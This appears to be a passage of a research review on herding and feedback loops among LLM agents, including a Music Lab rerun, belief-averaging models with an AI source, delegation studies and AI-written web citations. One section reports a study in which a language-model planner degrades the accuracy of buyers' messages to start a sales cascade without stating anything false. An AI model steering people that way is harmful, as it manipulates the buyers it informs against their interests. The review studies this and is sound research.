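Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later ones better than the songs' own appeal did in all 13 models. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the first 30 choices determined the later ranking almost completely. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of early luck, because all the agents read the same titles and lyrics, so early and later choices would be similar even without visible counts. This similarity cannot explain Gemma's result, since its later choices had little to do with what its agents preferred on their own.

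### Capability and self-correction

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though with only 13 models the weaker correlation is borderline and could be due to chance. More capable models were also less unpredictable relative to their own baselines.

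Capability and reasoning are hard to separate here because the reasoning models scored 32 on average and the others 11. The few overlapping cases don't settle the question. GPT-5 nano, a cheap reasoning model with a score of 19, diverged as much as some of the models that don't reason. The experiment did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Sol, which should herd less in this task if the trend holds.

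A group can also start badly and then recover. To test for this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with the independent ranking. When they applied the same test to the original human data, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 cases. The average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the songs were in random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were ranked.

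The models did not reliably correct for herding. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. More capable models had less to correct, but they did not correct it consistently either. Each world ended after 720 agents, so correction might have come later.

The lack of correction is consistent with cascade theory. In the theory, a mistaken cascade lasts forever unless something new arrives, such as a public test result or an agent with better evidence. Either can easily dislodge it. The experiment introduced no contrary public information, so it does not show whether a good test result would have corrected the models' herds. The human groups recovered without such information, which the simple cascade model does not allow. Hashemi and colleagues note that this can happen when people's own preferences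 are strong enough relative to the influence of the counts.

### Do models herd more than people?

On average, the models diverged from their baselines about nine times as much as people did under weak influence, and about four times as much under strong influence. These ratios are the least secure part of the study because the tasks differed. People listened to music, decided how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics, always tried four songs and made recommendations. In the weak-influence condition, people also saw a grid, while the agents saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues say that separating the effects of these differences from the effect of using models instead of people would require running the new design with people, which nobody has done.

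The size of the ratios also depends on the measure. Even without counts, the models' recommendations were far more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. Divergence rises steeply when a song goes from almost no share to a large one, and a concentrated baseline leaves more songs with almost no share. When measured by correlation with independent choices, six of the 13 models stayed closer to their own preferences under strong influence than people did, and four of those six were reasoning models. So the weaker models herded much more than people did, but the main evidence against the strongest ones is their failure to self-correct.

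The gap between people and models may be larger than it looks, because part of the human herding in the ranked worlds may have come from a habit of starting at the top of the list and not from the counts. In the independent worlds, people tended to pick songs near the top even though the order was random, while most of the models picked almost evenly from the whole list. Position cannot explain the models' herding under weak influence, where every agent saw a different random order.

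The main pattern held in two checks. Making the models' answers less random did not reduce the herding. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 but made the worlds only slightly more predictable.

All the agents in each world ran on the same model, and each acted only once. They did not discuss the songs or answer to a coordinator. The task had no correct answer, so the study can measure how far agents depart from what they would choose alone, but not how often they are wrong. Some of that departure may be reasonable, because an agent that has to recommend songs to others can sensibly consider what others have liked.

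### Agents that join a herd too slowly

Agents showed the opposite tendency in *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025). The study builds on the cascade theory and describes it in terms of public belief, the probability that an option is good, given only the choices so far. A rational agent ignores its own evidence once the public belief in either option exceeds the accuracy of that evidence. If the evidence is 70% accurate, a lead of one choice produces a public belief of exactly 70%, so the agent ignores its evidence only once the lead reaches two, which raises the public belief to 84.5%.

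Arghal and colleagues gave LG's EXAONE Deep 32B model a starting belief about whether a car was good, then a new signal, and compared its updated belief with the correct one. The model changed its belief too little when the signal supported it and too much when the signal contradicted it. Agents therefore kept responding to contrary evidence when rational agents would have ignored it, and they needed a stronger public belief to enter a cascade. In a simulated sequence of buyers considering a bad car, the group's belief that the car was good fell more slowly than the theory predicts, because an occasional favourable message pushed it back up.

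The study mainly examines a planner that decides how accurate each agent's private evidence will be. The planner might be a recommendation service that can write each customer either a vague or a carefully tailored message. It sees only the public choices and cannot lie or leave out unfavourable facts. Changing the accuracy from its usual level costs money.

A planner that wants agents to choose well should spend the most on accurate evidence when the public belief is near 50%, because clear evidence at that point helps everyone who comes later. As the belief strengthens, the planner should buy just enough accuracy to make an agent follow its own evidence, so that the agent's choice still informs others. Once the belief is very strong, the planner should stop spending.

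A planner that wants agents to buy the car regardless of its quality sometimes makes their messages less accurate. Suppose messages are normally 70% accurate and the public belief that the car is good has reached 65%. An agent that gets an unfavourable message will refuse to buy, which would damage the car's reputation with every later agent. If the planner makes the messages slightly less than 65% accurate, every agent buys regardless of the message it gets. Nobody learns anything from these purchases, so the public belief stays at 65% and the sales continue. The planner has started this cascade without making a false statement. If opinion is instead turning against the car, the planner pays for more accurate messages as a last attempt to change the agents' minds, and gives up when the cost is too high.

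A language model acting as the planner usually chose accuracies within 10% of the best ones. When the car was bad, planners whose goal was sales reduced the agents' welfare by 40% to 50% compared with having no planner. So a source can steer a population even if it sends every agent a different text, as long as the agents can see one another's choices and the source controls how much each agent learns.

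The finding that agents resist cascades rests on narrower evidence, from one model and one kind of purchase. The test of how the model updates its beliefs also gave it the starting belief directly, so the model didn't have to infer one from a crowd's behaviour.

### What could reconcile the two results

One likely explanation is that the agents' own evidence was stronger in one study than in the other. *Steering the Herd* gave each buyer a message about the car that was right at least 60% of the time in its baseline settings. In the Music Lab rerun, an agent choosing which four songs to read had only their titles to judge them by, besides the counts. With so little other evidence, even a rational agent would give the counts a lot of weight.

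*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models with evidence of different strengths. Each model received one private piece of evidence and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to each, where 1 is the correct weight. When all sources were 70% accurate, the models gave private evidence a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. When all sources were 55% accurate, they gave private evidence 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. It made no difference whether the advisers were people or AI models.

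An agent that strictly applied the 55% weights would copy the first choice it saw, so a cascade would start after one choice instead of two. The models were less consistent than that. When the private and public evidence cancelled out, they followed their private evidence 40% of the time, compared with 61% when the evidence was 70% accurate.

This supports the explanation but does not establish it. The 70% cases were about investments and the 55% cases were about criminal trials, so the subject changed along with the accuracy. Results were mixed at the third level, 66.7% in a medical task. The estimated weights slightly favoured the advisers, but when the evidence was tied, the models chose in line with their own evidence 54% of the time. Still, both this study and the Music Lab rerun used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the task matters as well as the model.

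The form of the social evidence probably matters too. A model can give each earlier choice too little weight and still join a herd if it adds up hundreds of them. Under the weights above, the model treats a 70% accurate adviser as if it were about 65% accurate. Twenty such advisers, taken as independent, would still outweigh almost any private evidence. If 18 of the 20 had only copied the first two, those 18 should add nothing, but an agent that sees only a count can't tell whether they copied.

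The Music Lab task also magnified small preferences, because an agent could recommend only the songs it had picked to read. Even a slight tendency to pick popular titles gave those songs more chances to be recommended, which made them more likely to be picked again. The drop in divergence when agents could read 12 songs fits this explanation.

To find out how much the accuracy of private evidence and the form of social evidence each contribute, researchers would need to vary both in one task, using the same models. They would also need to measure how agents respond to counts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* could predict how a group would share posts through a network from a single agent's behaviour only by measuring how that agent responded to the number of contacts who had shared.

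### Is the herding an artefact of the prompt?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a general objection to experiments of this kind. It reviewed 576 simulations in which language models stood in for human groups and concluded that many of the reported social behaviours came from how researchers had written the prompts. Two of the six requirements that PIMMUR stands for bear on herding. Agents should respond to one another, not to figures a researcher made up, and they should be unable to recognise the experiment.

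To test the objection, the researchers repeated an earlier study in which a prompt told a model how many other agents had chosen each answer to a question. In their version, the model talked with agents who favoured a particular answer and had to work out what the group thought. GPT-4o mini, the only model they tested, switched to the group's answer less often after these conversations. Across 2,152 questions, the odds of switching were 1.54 times as high when the prompt stated the counts. For example, if 40% of answers changed after a conversation, about 51% would change after a stated count.

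This shows that explicit counts increase herding, but the herding is still real. Some deployed agents will see explicit counts, such as order numbers in a marketplace or download figures in a tool directory, and for them a prompt that includes a count is the realistic test. Besides changing the format, the conversation also left the model less certain about what the majority thought.

The complaint about made-up figures doesn't apply to the Music Lab rerun, where every count came from earlier agents' real choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* accepts indirect influence through an environment that other agents have shaped. It also says that its requirements apply only to studies that use groups of machines to draw conclusions about people, not to studies of how those groups behave. By that standard, the objection applies to the comparison with human participants, which was already weak, but not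 to the finding about the models themselves.

The possibility that the models recognised the experiment is harder to dismiss. The Music Lab is famous, and a model that knows the original result might reproduce it. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested six recent models on the prompts from studies of conformity and peer influence, and at least three of the six identified the purpose of about 84% of the studies. Hashemi and colleagues do not report a similar check. But the more capable models herded less in the Music Lab rerun. If recognition were the main cause, we would expect them to herd more, because *The PIMMUR Principles* found that newer models identified experiments more often than older ones had in a smaller pilot review.

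## When the source learns from the agents it informs

The company that writes the briefing may also collect the thousand purchasing agents' price forecasts and use them to write the next edition. Each agent then reads a figure that depends partly on what the others read in the last edition. An error in one edition can therefore reappear in the next and look like agreement among a thousand readers.

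### Belief averaging on a network

Economists usually analyse such loops with the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Every agent starts with its own estimate of an unknown quantity. In each round, it replaces that estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the agents it listens to, which may include itself. If *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight agent *i* gives agent *j*, and *p*ⱼ(*t*) is agent *j*'s estimate in round *t*, then

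*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = the sum over all *j* of *T*ᵢⱼ × *p*ⱼ(*t*)

The weights in each agent's average add up to one and never change. If every agent hears from every other agent, directly or indirectly, the estimates converge on a single number, except in special cases where agents swap estimates forever. That number is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and an agent's influence is its weight in that average.

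An agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the agent. For example, if agent A averages the estimates of B and C, B copies A, and C copies B, then A and B each have 40% of the influence and C has 20%. C has half as much influence as A because only A listens to C, and A gives C's estimate half the weight.

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves when a large group that averages like this will learn the truth. If the starting estimates are right on average and have independent errors, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence of any member shrinks to zero. If one member keeps a fixed share *f* of the influence, its starting error enters the consensus with weight *f* however many others join. If all members start equally accurate,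 the effective number of agents can then never exceed 1/*f*². For example, a member with 25% of the influence limits a group of any size to the accuracy of 16 independent agents.

A widely read source can easily keep a fixed share of the influence as the number of agents grows. Suppose a thousand agents have ten connections each, every connection works in both directions, and each agent weights its connections equally. Influence is then proportional to the number of connections, so each agent has 0.1%. If a source connected to all thousand agents is added, it has 1,000 of the 12,000 connection ends, or 8.3% of the influence, and it would have the same share with a million agents.

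The source can have a large influence even if each agent gives it little weight. Golub and Jackson analyse a star-shaped network in which the agents listen only to themselves and to a central member. If each agent gives the centre a weight of 1%, and the centre gives all the agents together 1%, the centre has half of the influence. Its share depends on how much weight each agent gives it compared with how much it gives them in total.

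How quickly a group agrees does not show how accurate its answer is. Agreement takes one round whether the members all adopt one member's estimate, including its error, or weight one another equally and reach an average close to the truth.

### A source that trains on its readers

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI source to the DeGroot model. They have human readers in mind, but the equations apply equally to AI agents that average what they read. The source's output *a* and each agent's belief *p*ᵢ change as follows:

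*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρa*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*)*m*(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *β*ᵢ) × (the network average that agent *i* hears) + *β*ᵢ*a*(*t*)

Here *m*(*t*) is the average of the agents' current beliefs, weighted by how much each agent counts in the source's training data. These training weights may be unequal because some groups write more or are more visible online, or because the developer rebalances the data. Reliance, *β*ᵢ, is the weight agent *i* gives the source. Persistence, *ρ*, is how much of its previous output the source keeps at each update, so the source updates slowly when *ρ* is high. The agents take in the source's output on the context path, and their beliefs return to the source as training data.

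In the paper, a source improves learning if it reduces the learning gap, the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of all the starting estimates. That average is the best estimate the group could make with the information it had.

### How long the source's first statement lasts

If every agent gives the source the same weight *β*, the source's share of influence follows from the rule for calculating influence. The source gives itself a weight of *ρ*, and each agent gives it *β*. If *f* is its share and 1 − *f* is the agents' combined share, then

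*f* = *ρf* + *β*(1 − *f*), so *f* = *β*/(1 − *ρ* + *β*)

This formula holds for any network and any training weights. Golub and Jackson found the same formula for the centre of their star network. At *β* = 0.3, the source's opening statement has 75% of the weight in the final consensus if *ρ* = 0.9, and 25% if *ρ* = 0.1.

Suppose the agents' forecasts of the price of cardboard average $100, which is correct, and the first briefing mistakenly gives $110. If all the agents have equal influence on one another and equal training weights, their average forecast and the briefing change like this:

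| Round | Agents, slow source (*ρ* = 0.9) | Briefing, slow source | Agents, fast source (*ρ* = 0.1) | Briefing, fast source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100.00 | $110.00 | $100.00 | $110.00 |
| 1 | $103.00 | $109.00 | $103.00 | $101.00 |
| 2 | $104.80 | $108.40 | $102.40 | $102.80 |
| 3 | $105.88 | $108.04 | $102.52 | $102.44 |
| Final | $107.50 | $107.50 | $102.50 | $102.50 |

The fast source soon loses its error because it adopts the agents' beliefs, while the slow source keeps its error until the agents have moved most of the way towards it.

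Acemoglu and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the source starts with no opinion of its own, so its first output is the training-weighted average of the agents' starting beliefs. Persistence is then useful because it preserves a record of what the agents thought before they influenced one another. As *ρ* approaches 1, the consensus approaches that first average. But if a model bases its first briefing on its own interpretation of the news, that briefing can contain a mistake, which persistence also preserves.

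A slow source is worse than a fast one after a single early mistake, but better when it keeps repeating an error. Suppose the source overestimates the agents' average by $1 at every update. In this model nothing pulls the beliefs back to the truth, so they rise forever, by about 8 cents a round with the slow source and 23 cents with the fast one.

### Why fast updating is fragile

The paper's main theorem is about the loop between the source and a population divided into a majority and a minority, where agents are more likely to be connected to members of their own group. Even without a source, the majority's influence is greater than its share of the population. For example, if the majority is twice as large as the minority, and an agent is five times as likely to be connected to any given member of its own group as to an outsider, the majority makes up 67% of the agents but has 76% of the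 influence.

The source's designer can correct this if they know how the population is connected and how much each group relies on the source. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of training weights then always reduces the learning gap, at any updating speed. In the example above, if all agents have a reliance of 0.3 and the training weights match the groups' sizes, the majority's influence falls to 71% with fast updating (*ρ* = 0.1) and to 68% with slow updating (*ρ* = 0.9).

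If the designer does not know who relies on the source, no single division of the training weight is sure to work. Suppose *ρ* = 0.1. If almost nobody in the majority reads the source, it mainly carries majority opinion to the minority, so it helps only if the majority has less than 48% of the training weight. If instead the majority relies on it almost entirely and the minority hardly reads it, the source carries minority opinion to the majority, and it overcorrects unless the majority has more than 62% of the training weight.

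According to the theorem, some training weights improve learning in every case the designer has to allow for when *ρ* is above a threshold, but essentially none do when it is below. Slow updating helps because the source then depends less on beliefs that it and the network have already distorted.

The threshold can be very high. When the majority is twice as large as the minority, the formulas in the proof give a threshold of about 0.69 if the designer knows that agents are exactly five times as likely to connect within their group as outside it. The threshold rises to about 0.90 if the designer knows only that this ratio is between 5 and 10, and to about 0.98 if the range is 5 to 41. At 0.98, the source needs 34 rounds to replace half of its old output.

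These thresholds are high partly because the same training weights have to work for every possible combination of reliance in the two groups, including the case where one group trusts the source almost completely and the other almost ignores it. A developer with even rough data on who uses its model could rule out many of these combinations. The theorem therefore shows that a developer whose source updates fast needs a fair idea of how much each group relies on it, not that fast updating must do harm.

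When both groups rely on the source equally, its effect on learning depends on the weight the developer gives each group in training. If the majority's weight is too high (above 80% when the majority is twice the minority's size), the source always makes learning worse, and more so the more divided the groups are. When reliance is low, favouring the minority helps only if the groups are moderately divided. If they mix freely, there is little to correct and the source overcorrects. If they hardly mix, their other contacts do too little to offset the source's bias towards the minority.

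### One global source or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global source with two local ones. There are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each local source covers one topic and trains only on the group that knows about that topic. That group also relies on the source more than the other group does. The global source covers both topics and uses the same training weights for each.

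The paper proves that the local sources improve learning on both topics compared with having no source, and that replacing them with the global source worsens learning on at least one topic. If the correct answer on each topic is 1 and the uninformed group starts at 0, the final consensus equals the informed group's influence, so the learning gap is one minus that influence. Under the global source, each group has the same influence on both topics, and the two groups' influences add up to one. The two gaps then also add up to one, so improving learning on one topic worsens it on the other. With local sources, the gaps add up to less than one, so the global source must do worse on at least one topic.

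For the two groups in the earlier example, the gaps without any source are 0.24 and 0.76. Suppose local sources have a persistence of 0.5, and agents give a weight of 0.5 to the source on their own group's topic and 0.1 to the other source. The gaps then fall to 0.08 and 0.34.

The global source loses because it must give each group the same weight on every topic, so this result does not show that several sources are generally better than one. A developer could train a single model to give more weight to doctors on medicine and to shippers on freight. If agents also adjusted how much they rely on it by topic, this model would be mathematically identical to the local sources. The local sources' advantage comes from training on people who know the subject, which matters for proposals to use several sources as a remedy.

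The assumption that uninformed agents start at 0 also contributes, because the model averages those zeros in as if they were opinions. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) treats agents without information separately, and the outcome can be worse. Some networks would combine everyone's information if all agents started with some, but end up reflecting a single agent's starting estimate when only a few do. A shared source could easily be that agent if most readers had no view before they read it.

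### Readers that learn whom to trust

In the DeGroot model, agents do not account for where an estimate came from. A purchasing agent that receives the same figure from the briefing and from five other readers treats it as six separate estimates, and it may not recognise its own earlier forecast in the briefing. An agent that tracked the origin of estimates would give the source less weight after detecting that it was repeating its readers. Acemoglu and colleagues leave reliance that changes with experience to future work.

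In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) replace the fixed weights with learned ones. Their agents act one after another. Each sees some of the data and the predictions of certain earlier agents, and learns how best to combine them from past cases with known outcomes. If the chain is long and each kind of data keeps reappearing along it, the last agent's predictions approach those of a single model with access to all the data.

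Learned weights may still fail when a central agent collects predictions from many others. Suppose a supplier understates its delivery times by varying amounts that are unrelated to the true times. One agent knows only the amount of the understatement, and another knows only the quoted time. Adding the two gives the exact delivery time. But the understatement alone doesn't help predict the delivery time, so the first agent's best prediction is the long-run average, and the central agent never learns the understatement. If the understatement varies as much as the true delivery time, the central agent's error has half the variance of the true delivery time even with perfect weights.

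Kearns and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the agents around the centre collectively hold all the data. So a source that learns only its readers' conclusions may be unable to recover what they know, however carefully it weights those conclusions. No agent in the study hears from a later one, so the study does not cover the feedback loop itself.

### Readers that receive new evidence

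The 75% in the earlier example is permanent only because the agents learn nothing new after the start. Real purchasing agents receive invoices and delivery records. If each agent gives 10% of its weight in every round to new, accurate evidence and divides the rest as before, with a reliance of 0.3, the briefing's opening mistake fades completely. The error eventually halves about every 31 rounds with the slow source (*ρ* = 0.9) and about every 9 rounds with the fast one (*ρ* = 0.1).

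A constant slant does not fade. If the briefing always adds $1 to the agents' average forecast, the agents end up $2.70 too high at either speed. If it instead added $1 to the true price, they would be only $0.73 too high. The loop makes the slant's effect nearly four times as large in this example, because each edition adds another dollar to forecasts that earlier editions have already raised.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors in such a loop die out and when they grow. Their model tracks the size of the error in what people believe and in what an AI system produces. People get a share *q* of their information from the AI system and the rest from one another. In each round, checking or forgetting removes a share *d* of the errors. Sharing among people multiplies errors by *k*, and a regulator filters out a share *g* of the AI system's error before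 release. Errors die out if

(1 − *d*)[(1 − *q*)*k* + *q*(1 − *g*)] < 1

With no checking, filtering or amplification, the left side is 1. An error then neither dies out nor grows without limit, as with the opening mistake in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. If sharing doesn't amplify errors, any amount of checking eventually removes them. But if *k* = 1.5 and people get 30% of their information from the AI system, checking has to remove more than 26% of the errors in each round. Filtering out half of the AI system's error lowers this threshold to 17%.

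The system's retraining speed affects how fast errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens, so it does not appear in the condition. This does not contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, whose threshold concerns how far a stable consensus lies from the best one.

The condition implies, suspiciously, that when *k* is above 1, getting more information from AI makes the system more stable. This follows from Bos and Bosi's assumption that errors multiply when people share them but not when the AI system passes them on. There is little reason to expect this assumption to hold when the readers are agents that automatically repost a source's text.

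### Sharing how to read the evidence

New evidence corrects beliefs only if agents interpret it correctly, and a source can also influence how they interpret it. In *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026), agents receive new evidence every round and can still all become certain of something false.

The agents exchange their beliefs about which hypothesis is true and their interpretation of each hypothesis, meaning how often they would expect to see each kind of evidence if it were true. In every round, an agent separately averages the interpretations and the beliefs it hears, then uses the averaged interpretation to update its belief on a new private observation. The two kinds of message can travel over different networks, so an agent may adopt one neighbour's interpretation and another's beliefs.

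Over time, all the agents converge on one interpretation, which is closest to those of the most influential agents in the interpretation network. If one hypothesis best fits the combined evidence under that interpretation, every agent becomes certain of it.

In the paper's example, two communities are deciding whether a vaccine works. In both, 70% of people have had the vaccine and they make up 40% of severe cases, so the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. The first community expects vaccinated people to make up 30% of severe cases if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't, so it correctly concludes that the vaccine works.

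The second community expects 5% if the vaccine works and 80% if it doesn't. By that standard, each vaccinated case is 16 times as likely if the vaccine has failed, while each unvaccinated case is only 4.75 times as likely if it works. In a typical ten cases, four are vaccinated and six are not, so the evidence favours failure by

16⁴/4.75⁶ ≈ 5.7 to 1

More cases only make this community more certain of its mistake.

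Suppose the first community has 90% of the influence over beliefs and the second has 90% of the influence over interpretations. If they exchange only beliefs, both conclude that the vaccine works, but if they also exchange interpretations, both conclude that it doesn't, even though neither has seen any false data. If the communities swap roles, the results also swap, so sharing interpretations corrects the community that was wrong.

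Sharing interpretations can mislead agents even if they all start with accurate ones. If the vaccine prevents 57% of severe disease in one region and 98% in another, no single standard for judging whether it works fits both regions. The group can settle on a standard so demanding that the vaccine seems not to work in the first region. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that when every agent's interpretation of the true hypothesis already matches its own data, sharing interpretations never helps the group find the truth and sometimes stops it from doing so.

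The paper does not model an AI source, but a widely read briefing could easily be the most influential interpreter in a network. Suppose purchasing agents read in it that reliable suppliers almost never deliver late. Agents that adopt this standard will count ordinary delays as signs that a supplier is failing. New delivery records won't correct these agents, and their forecasts will then feed back into the briefing as evidence that the supplier is in trouble.

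This result depends on agents never testing their interpretations against the data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides describe this lack of testing as the main limitation of their model. The second community expected vaccinated people to make up either 5% or 80% of severe cases, and the actual figure was 40%. An agent that compared these figures would see that neither expectation was close, and could question the standard before rejecting the vaccine.

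## AI summaries and AI-written web pages as evidence

On the context path, an agent often has only a model's account of documents it never opens, so it can't test an interpretation against the data.

### From document to decision

Suppose a port authority announces a 30% chance that a strike will delay shipments by a week. A trade newsletter reports that the union expects to settle. The model at the information company reads both and writes in the morning briefing that shipments through the port will be a week late. A purchasing agent reads that line, orders from another supplier, and notes in its firm's records that the usual supplier is late.

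When the model wrote the briefing, it stated a 30% chance as fact and left out the newsletter's dissenting report. The agent then wrote a note that mentions neither the briefing nor the port authority. An agent that finds the note next month could mistake it for a record of the firm's own experience with the supplier.

An AI summary that omits its source's uncertainty can, by that omission alone, change the decisions of many agents. Suppose a thousand firms each have an agent deciding whether to switch suppliers to avoid a late delivery. Switching costs each firm $1,000, and the losses from a delay are spread evenly across the firms from nothing to $5,000. If the agents know the chance of delay is 30%, they should switch only when a delay would cost their firm more than $3,333, so about 333 switch. If they believe the delay is certain, they switch whenever it would cost more than $1,000,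 so 800 switch.

### How delegation hides a conflict

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often an agent that reads documents for another agent reports the contradictions in them. They used 11 tasks in which agents read a company's documents and write a report on its risks. Without telling the agents, they changed figures in some of the documents to create 73 conflicts, such as two different revenue figures for the same year. A report passed only if it pointed out the contradiction and described the figures accurately.

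Three models did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with roughly the same budget. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and could not open any itself. In the third, the lead agent could both read the documents and create workers.

| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
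|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead must delegate | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Lead may delegate | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |

Forced delegation let the agents cover more documents, so they found both figures more often. Detection still fell, because the workers left figures out of their reports to the lead. The workers read both figures in 301 of 438 cases but reported both in only 106 of those.

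In 190 of the 301 cases, different workers read the two conflicting revenue figures. A worker who sees only one figure can't notice the conflict and has no particular reason to mention the figure. At least one figure went missing in 73.2% of these cases, compared with 50.5% when a single worker read both. Splitting the figures also reversed the benefit of delegating. When one worker read both figures, the delegating groups flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, and agents working alone flagged 22.5% of the same ones. When the figures were split between workers, the groups flagged 10.0% and the lone agents 18.9%.

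When the lead received both figures from one worker, the final report flagged 52 of 72 conflicts, perhaps because the worker had already noticed the contradiction. When the figures arrived in separate workers' reports, the final report flagged only 6 of 35.

The loss between workers and lead is a firmer result than the overall fall in detection, from 71 flagged conflicts to 58. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points in each of the two GPT models but rose by 2.1 points in Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku had the most room to improve through delegation, because it found both figures only 21.2% of the time when it worked alone. All the conflicts were numerical, and forced delegation changed several things at once by requiring workers, splitting up the documents and keeping the lead from reading them.

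All three models detected the most conflicts when the lead could choose whether to create workers. Haiku created them in every run. The GPT models did so in fewer than half, and their workers supplied both figures in only one of 146 cases for each model. With all three models, the lead could open the documents. The 1,000 purchasing agents read only the briefing and cannot open the documents, so if the briefing leaves out a conflict, the disputed fact will look settled to all of them.

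### When an answer becomes a web page

The information company in this example starts from documents that people wrote. An agent that searches the web may instead retrieve a page that another model wrote. This can create a loop in which a model answers a question, someone publishes the answer as an article, a search engine retrieves the article, and other models cite it when they answer the same question. The same page may also end up in the training data of later models.

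Plenty of AI-written text is available to retrieve. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI has written about half of new English-language web articles since early 2025, a share that has stopped growing. The estimate comes from a sample of 55,400 pages by Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on how to appear in AI search results.

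Estimates of how often AI assistants cite AI-generated pages differ widely. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* classifies 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that about 16% of the cited pages they could read were AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

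The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Most of Graphite's questions ask for a comparison of products, businesses or places, and marketers have good reason to publish pages that answer them. On its other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. The detection software also differed. Graphite counted pages that mixed human and AI text as AI-generated, while Allaham and Diakopoulos chose their detector to avoid overestimates. In a test on news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31% of the articles. Readers cannot rely on pages to disclose AI use. None of the 200 flagged pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos checked did so.

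It is less clear whether assistants favour AI-written pages over human ones. In a study by Kakimov and colleagues, described in *User First Intelligence* (2026), the AI Overviews above Google's search results cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones on questions about health, money and similar matters, even after the researchers accounted for how highly each document ranked. When Graphite gave GPT-5.2 a set of pages to answer from, the model cited 9.4% of the AI-generated pages and 7.4% of the human ones, and this small difference vanished once the firm accounted for the pages' quality. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* that the greater danger comes later, once AI-written pages dominate the results and crowd out other sources, because low-quality or deliberately misleading pages can then enter the results too.

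### Simulating the loop

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, built a miniature web to see whether different models become more alike by reading one another's output. They started with a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, of which 7 were positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative. In each round, three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral each read a random half of the pool and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. One answer from each model was then added to the pool. By round 60, the pool held 200 posts, 90% of them from the models.

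Wang and colleagues had each model answer 40 times per round and compared the models' average answers. The combined distance between these averages fell from about 20 to about 5. At the start, the Llama model predicted a stable price near $30,000 while the market waited for an interest-rate decision, and the DeepSeek model cited adoption by PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla. At the end, all three models gave nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, regulation, volatility and security, with no mention of the price or the companies.

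Convergence has the same cause here as in the belief-averaging models. Each model moves towards the average of what it reads, which consists more and more of earlier averages. In a simplified version that Wang and colleagues analyse mathematically, the expected gap between two models shrinks by about 63% each round. The experiment covered only one question and added no new human posts. Wang and colleagues do not consider convergence good or bad in itself.

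Graphite ran a much larger set of simulations with newer models, which its researchers also describe in an academic paper, *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026). For each of 1,019 questions, they collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. They gave a model the text of these pages and had it answer the question ten times. They then removed the citations from an answer, had the model expand it into an article, and put the article among the pages for the next round.

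One simulation design replaced every page with new articles in each round, and another replaced one page per round. The most realistic design added each new article to a pool with the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages. Graphite counted a question asking for a list of named things as collapsed when all ten answers named the same ones. It counted any other question as collapsed when every pair of answers it checked said essentially the same thing. The main comparison used GPT-5.2 Chat, with 101 list questions and 57 others.

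| Design | List questions collapsed at start | At end | Other questions collapsed at start | At end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every page | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace one page per round | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Add one page to a searchable pool | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |

Of all 1,528 simulations, including those with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. A control run without self-authored pages did not collapse.

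The new articles had an effect out of proportion to their number. When a single self-authored page replaced one of the originals, 22.8% of list questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when all the pages were self-authored. The model cited 38.9% of the self-authored pages available to it, about four times the rate for other AI-generated pages. Self-authored pages scored higher on quality, especially for answering the question directly, but after Graphite controlled for eight quality ratings, being self-authored still raised a page's citation rate by 26 percentage points.

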